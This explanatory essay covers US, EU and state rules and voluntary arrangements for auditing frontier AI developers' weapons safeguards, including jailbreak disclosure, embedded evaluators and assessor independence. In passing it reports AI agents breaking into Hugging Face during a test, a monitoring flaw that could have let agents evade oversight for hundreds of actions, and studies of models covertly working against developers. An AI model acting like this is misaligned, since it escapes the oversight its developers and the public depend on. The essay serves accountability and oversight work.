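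From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond those states' laws. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so citizens can't sue under it.

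The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. If the company promises "appropriate" testing of a classifier in that framework, the auditor might confirm that it kept its promise without finding out whether the classifier works. SaferAI reviewed these frameworks and found a lot of wording like this. An audit would be more useful against selective reporting if the company committed in its framework to publishing every serious jailbreak, because the auditor could then compare the published list with the internal one.

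California passed two more laws in September 2026, both concerning the auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the system as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organizations. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as proof of good conduct. That seems sensible, since a favorable audit could otherwise protect a company from responsibility for a bad safeguard.

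The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors, due by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can sell the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove offenders from the registry or refer them to the Attorney General. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, so the law gives the public some information about who did the audit but not necessarily about what they found.

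| Law | Does it require safeguard tests? | Must outsiders take part? | What does the public get? | Who sees more? | Are misleading claims illegal? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes, adversarial testing | Generally, under the Code | Some summaries, under the Code | The Commission | Yes, if made to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
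| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | No set test; companies follow their own framework | No, but they must disclose outsiders' role | Framework and summaries, with redactions | The state, through confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, with a good-faith exemption | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | No audit | Similar to California | – | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million |
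| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Similar to California | Yes, an annual audit | Also an audit summary and redacted report | The auditor | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (criteria by 2028) | No | No | The criteria for approving auditors | – | Misstatements can cost an auditor its approval | Loss of approval |
| California AB 1405 (registry by 2029) | No | No, but auditors must register | The registry | The audited company | – | Removal and referral to the Attorney General |

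### A federal bill that may not survive

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The most relevant proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July.

In some ways the bill is tougher than the state laws. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and it would set penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their protections were adequate and report to the government at least every six months. Adequacy is a harder test than compliance because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

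The bill is weaker than California's law on public claims. It would prohibit only statements that a company knows to be inaccurate or misleading, and only in the reports it must publish with each model. An exaggerated claim in a blog post or an interview could violate California's law but not the bill.

The bill would also let companies redact anything needed to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A weapons classifier is a risk-prevention mechanism, so the public might learn even less about safeguards than it does now. Companies would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any document they redact, but this conflicts with another clause that requires them to send officials the redacted version of the audit report.

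As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws remain in force, but no full text had appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

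Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies among the subjects lawmakers have promised to investigate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. A federal law could also affect the Illinois audits, because complying with equally strict federal rules could count as complying with the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

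### Misleading customers and investors

General laws against deception apply to AI companies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement cites an amount of testing, the company needs to have done that much. This standard suits claims about safeguards well, since the FTC could demand the records behind a claim of "1,000 hours" of testing.

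Consumer law mostly protects customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not care how it handles questions about nerve agents, and the victims of an attack may never have used it. A company could argue that its claim didn't influence anyone's purchase. The FTC also usually responds to a first offense with an order about future conduct, then fines the company if it disobeys.

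Reuters reported in September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An inquiry isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the confirmation alone doesn't show that the FTC is looking at claims about weapons safeguards.

Investors may be better placed than customers to hold a developer accountable. US securities law prohibits false statements and half-truths about facts that would matter to someone buying or selling shares. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that pure silence doesn't violate the main antifraud rule on misleading statements. Under that rule, a developer that never mentioned jailbreaks would be legally safer than one that announced "no universal jailbreak in biology" while hiding one in chemistry. Investors also have to show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it, and that the deception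 lost them money. The rules for public share offering documents are stricter, because investors generally don't have to prove intent. That could soon matter for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in June.

### The people who could contradict a developer

None of these laws will do much against a misleading claim unless someone has evidence that it is misleading. SB 53 gives some protection to employees who come forward, by prohibiting contracts that stop certain employees from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific danger to the public. So a staff tester who sees the company hide a serious jailbreak may be able to report it, even if her contract requires secrecy. But lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, so an outside red-teamer who saw the same thing couldn't rely on SB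 53.

People who find jailbreaks independently have other problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give the fullest account of these in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They also have firsthand experience of reporting jailbreaks, which few people have.

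Researchers found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For weapons content, both companies use bug bounties. To take part, a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The company then grades the submission using criteria that the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

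These terms weaken the public claims that companies base on their bounties. Suppose a participant finds a technique she considers universal, but the company decides it falls short. The company can truthfully report that nobody met its criteria, and the participant can't tell anyone she disagrees. The terms are also unclear about whether she may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

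Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Google's chatbot has a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, but neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

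Researchers who search for jailbreaks could also lose their accounts in the middle of a study, or worry about being sued after reporting the results. Searching for jailbreaks violates the companies' usage policies, and a monitoring system may not be able to tell an honest tester from an attacker, since both ask for the same forbidden things. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre called on AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to protect them from account bans. Software companies often make similar promises to people who look for security flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that those promises may not cover jailbreaks.

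Even well-connected testers have limited influence. FAR.AI has contacts at most of the major developers, but in Gleave's experience these companies listen, then dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

The silence may have a legal explanation. A record of a jailbreak report could help a victim's lawyers show that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting risks. They have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a report was ignored deliberately or lost in a badly organized inbox. SB 53 might create the opposite incentive, because a company that avoided learning about jailbreaks would find it harder to show that its claims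 were reasonable.

Better terms are clearly possible. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a program for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without an NDA. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies, but the program doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the cyber and weapons programs to outside pressure on Anthropic. That may be part of the reason, but a dangerous answer about a pathogen is also harder to neutralize than a software flaw. Attack code stops working once customers install a fix for the flaw, while the answer about the pathogen stays just as useful.

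### Does open reporting help attackers?

Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons content could do real damage. In the earlier example with invented numbers, it was the most harmful change. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers shouldn't post powerful jailbreaks on social media.

They propose instead that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, with NDAs still covering full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers right away. Companies would publish their grading criteria, and ideally an independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the company would count it in its published statistics.

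Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this work. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak with help from specialists, and warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the repair period, it would help the researcher publish, pay them a reward from a fund financed by the developers, and release figures for each model on how many jailbreaks were submitted, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

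Software security has had an organization like this since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, which accepts reports of flaws, helps the affected companies fix them and publishes advisories afterward. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to take part.

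The comparison with software is imperfect because a company can often fix a software flaw completely, while a patch for a jailbreak may leave close variations that still work. Google has argued that repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure program is therefore the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's experience with the government testers supports both sides, since it fixed what they found but in one case had to restructure its safeguards to do so. By September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre were examining how well software disclosure methods would carry over to AI safeguards.

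A fixed deadline is also riskier for weapons content. If a developer misses it, publication may expose a weakness that still exists, but if the deadline keeps moving, the developer has little reason to hurry. A clearinghouse would be an attractive target for thieves because it would store working jailbreaks for many models in one place. It would need strong security, and it might be wise to delete the exact prompts once the developers had fixed the problem.

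These objections apply much less to totals, which give attackers little they can use. Suppose the clearinghouse reported that it had received 40 jailbreaks for a model in a year and rated ten of them as severe, while the developer had rated only three as severe. The public would learn a lot about the developer's grading. Figures on unfixed jailbreaks would need more care, because they might encourage people to keep looking, but the clearinghouse could delay publishing them for a few months.

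For now, developers can mostly decide how to respond when a stranger reports a jailbreak. SB 53 requires them to give the public a way to contact them, but it doesn't require them to reply. An email address that sends automated answers, like the one Barton-Cooper wrote to, would probably meet the requirement.

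## Can auditors and embedded evaluators stand in for the public?

An auditor can read company records that an outsider who reports a jailbreak never sees, and can publish a conclusion without publishing the evidence. Investors already rely on this arrangement. They see a company's accounts and a signed opinion from an auditor who has checked them, but not the company's invoices or bank statements.

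Auditors could supply many of the missing facts about weapons safeguards. Suppose a company tested its safeguards for 1,000 hours and fixed a universal jailbreak at hour 900. An auditor with the test logs could report the fix and its timing without describing the jailbreak. She could also report how strictly the company defined "universal", or what miss rate it measured after loosening a classifier.

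With an auditor, the public would no longer have to judge the evidence itself. It would still have to decide whether to trust her, which requires knowing what she saw, who paid her and whether she was free to publish unwelcome findings.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. Independent experts with secure access to private information would verify developers' claims about safety and security. They would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, which includes weapons; unintended behavior by the model; theft of models or data; and social harms such as addiction.

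Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues consider a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or at Level 4, where auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

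Suppose a company claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for biology. At Level 1, an auditor might read the company's test report and try some attacks of her own. At Level 2, she might also read the raw logs, interview the testers and examine how managers used the results. She would need something close to Level 4 to be sure the company hadn't hidden a second set of logs.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. This could include the model's internals, training records, the company's use of computing power, the minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize it for them.

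Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically once those conditions no longer hold. Weapons safeguards badly need this rule, because even a perfect audit of Fable 5's launch version would have stopped being valid when Anthropic retrained the biology classifier.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal, and all three organizations later signed agreements to assess OpenAI. The three organizations may gain from demand for audits. However, the contributors also include many academics, and not every contributor endorses every claim in the proposal.

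### Lessons from older kinds of auditing

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". Hiring an outsider hasn't always worked either. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation.

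They would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships, require a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and industry, and standardize contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that last idea. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists led by Esther Duflo arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked by other people. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories also polluted less. The economists introduced the changes together, so the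 improvement can't be credited to central payment alone. Rechecking would also be harder for AI safeguards, because repeating a month-long search for jailbreaks takes more work than measuring a chimney's smoke again.

Honest findings also need someone to act on them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from federal examiners when it failed in 2023, about three times the average for similar banks.

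### Anthropic's three evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access the same day. These evaluators, called embedded evaluators, are supposed to have access close to an employee's.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming and testing model safeguards, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. The work could cover weapons classifiers, but Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement which safeguards would be tested. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" and said the details were "still being worked out", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns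 with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

The two companies were already close business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore sells services built around the models it will evaluate.

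Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, is much firmer. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms that Anthropic published on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction but can't reveal what Anthropic removed.

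According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work separate even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

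If METR assessed weapons safeguards, the exclusion of customer data would matter a lot, because METR couldn't sample real conversations for misuse that the monitoring had missed.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that also tested OpenAI's Astra, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report at the company's request. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. But Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

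*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded one of its verdicts from February. An outsider such as SecureBio could now check whether any of those exchanges contained dangerous help and whether similar gaps remain. Under the present terms, SecureBio couldn't publish the answer unless Anthropic agreed.

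### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. The assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. The first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use".

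Those safeguards seem to be mostly systems that monitor OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehavior. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. It also plans another test of the systems that monitor agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of these tasks involves attacking the filters that stop a ChatGPT user from getting help with a weapon.

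Apollo has published the clearest terms of the four. It will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

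It is harder for Apollo to publish what OpenAI employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can report this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether uncomfortable facts known only to its staff are published.

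Critics said the terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

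In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

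The table compares the seven arrangements. A dash means that the point is left open.

| Assessor | Access | Off limits | Money and business ties | Publication | Are weapons safeguards in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | "Comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled | – | Anthropic pays; Accenture has a business built around Claude | More limited than METR's | Possibly, under "model safeguards" |
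| METR, at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of internal risk teams | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | METR uses its own funds | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge | Not among its published reviews |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A narrow review of one chapter | – | – | Needs Anthropic's approval | Yes, chemical and biological |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or property reasons | – | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Not among its tasks |
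| METR, at OpenAI | One large training run and its monitoring records | Other training runs, in the first phase | METR takes no money from AI companies | – | Not among its tasks |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Approved models, documents and researchers | – | – | – | Not among its tasks |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models | – | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI | Not among its tasks |

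### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints clauses that are more relevant to weapons than most of the agreements with evaluators. The companies agreed to monitor their models in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", to have an internal team check those controls, and to have an independent outsider assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and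 make sure the company fixed any problems.

The four commitments include no promise to publish anything, and they set no terms for the outsider's access or funding. They also don't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accept that laws might make sense later.

For now, each company can largely decide what counts as keeping the promise. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, but none of the four assessors is assigned to test the company's defenses against biological or chemical misuse.

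### What evaluators have reported so far

The findings published so far barely cover weapons, but they show what outsiders can do with inside access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

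OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose those redactions, so readers of the summary couldn't tell how much OpenAI had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and METR's October terms with Anthropic provide it.

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) later issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed there.

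An outsider read private material, disagreed with the company in public and apparently got it to change its report. METR's list of publications includes no comparable disagreement about a weapons safeguard. METR's 20 October and 5 November reviews of Anthropic's August report cover misaligned models and automated research.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the developer?

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. They wrote that AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay shouldn't depend on its findings.

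Accenture doesn't seem to meet the condition about other business. Its fee from Anthropic may be less of a problem than its own sales, since a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt a business that Accenture has trained thousands of people to run. The arrangement also seems to conflict with Anthropic's criteria, which Clubic summarizes as expertise, access, freedom to publish and independence, with no shares in the developer or financial dependence on it.

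Anthropic can fairly reply that few organizations could expand this work quickly. It has also said that the deal isn't exclusive and that several evaluators should eventually work in each company. Accenture may do excellent technical work, and its results would be useful to Anthropic's engineers. But the public would have more reason to trust those results if someone without a stake in selling Claude could repeat the most important tests.

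METR comes much closer to the letter's standard. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months from other sources. Critics including David Sacks, who defended the government's shutdown of Fable 5, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. AI safety researchers are a small community, and friendship or shared beliefs can influence judgment as money can. But METR criticized Anthropic's risk report, so in at least one case those ties didn't prevent an unwelcome conclusion.

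Goodfire's independence is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI. OpenAI might also still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it.

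### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to miss problems in whatever it doesn't reach. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted that the comparison isn't perfect. Krell replies that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. Bank examiners also work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

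A shortage of people and time can limit how much evidence investigators analyze themselves, as happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Three outside researchers later examined the records. According to Mother Jones, they spent six days on site and had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI summaries used to keep sensitive material from auditors could have the same flaws.

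Small teams can still find flaws. Two researchers found the ones in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks. One working jailbreak disproves a claim that none exists, however few people looked for it. A small team's failure to find one is much weaker evidence, for the same reasons that limit any failed search. Six people at Anthropic could probably identify a bad safeguard, but they would struggle to certify that every safeguard works.

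### Access that a company can take away

All of these agreements are voluntary. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a developer in the United States can mostly decide whether to let an evaluator in, what to show it and whether to invite it back. Apollo's pilot ends after four months. An evaluator that hopes for a renewal has a reason to soften its criticism.

METR's case is encouraging so far. In May, METR told the public that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. But this was one developer's choice, made under heavy public pressure. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

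The companies' main worry, that evaluators will leak trade secrets to rivals, has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. For weapons work, a leak could also expose working jailbreaks. These risks are good reasons for secure rooms, company laptops and background checks, but weaker reasons for letting a developer approve each conversation an evaluator has with its staff, because an employee who knows about an embarrassing failure may be the person the evaluator most needs to meet.

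A court can order a company to hand over information that an evaluator can only request. California sued OpenAI in the week the four assessors were announced, according to ITPro. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". His lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

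### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company said it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

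Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations and implied he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies this and calls OpenAI's reason a pretext. Wang warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI disputes all of this. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that an investigation had uncovered a serious breach beyond what they described in their letter to its leadership. It also said that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups.

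The two accounts may overlap. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Someone whose job is to brief evaluators could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, or a company could use such a rule to remove a critic. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't decide between these explanations.

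Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so it hasn't pulled back entirely, though the agreement's scope was narrower than METR had wanted. The effect on other employees is harder to see. With an approved list, staff at least know whom they may talk to, but someone who isn't on it now has an obvious reason to keep quiet. California's SB 53 may not help them much, because it protects reports to state and federal authorities, not reports to METR.

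### What should an assessor's statement contain?

Suppose an assessor announces that a company's biology safeguards are "robust". It would be far more useful to read something like this invented statement:

> For three weeks in November, four of us attacked the biology classifiers in the public app. We didn't test the version sold through cloud providers. The company refused our request for its log of earlier jailbreaks. It also removed two paragraphs from our report, and we think one of them contained nothing dangerous. We found no universal jailbreak, but we wouldn't be surprised if a specialist found one within a month. One of us thinks the company should have delayed the launch.

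The scope of an audit is worth checking first, because "safeguards" can refer to many different things. If Apollo praises OpenAI's safeguards, it will probably mean the detection of misbehaving models, but a newspaper could easily report the praise as good news about biological weapons. The audit's date is worth checking too, because safeguards change.

The access a company refused is nearly as important. Both METR and Apollo have promised to describe the limits of their work. Readers should be most cautious when the refused material is what a company would need to hide if its claim were false, as with the log of earlier jailbreaks. A refusal doesn't prove that the claim is false, but it means the assessor can't vouch for that part of it.

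A redaction is easier to accept when the assessor has seen the hidden text and can comment on it. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) included a section on the redactions in its review of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. If the assessor isn't allowed to mention redactions, as in the OpenAI pilot, even a long and frank summary may omit the most important information.

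An assessor that reports its confidence honestly separates what it checked from what it took on trust. METR acknowledged in 2025 that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review. The review therefore provides much less assurance than auditors would need to rule out deception. Readers can still learn a lot from it, but it doesn't prove that the company told the truth.

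Disagreement is a good sign, whether between the assessor and the company or within the assessor's own team. METR's May review is more convincing than praise alone would have been, because it shows that METR could reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it. An assessor may always agree with a company because the company is unusually careful, but readers can only tell by checking whether the assessor's contract would have let it disagree.
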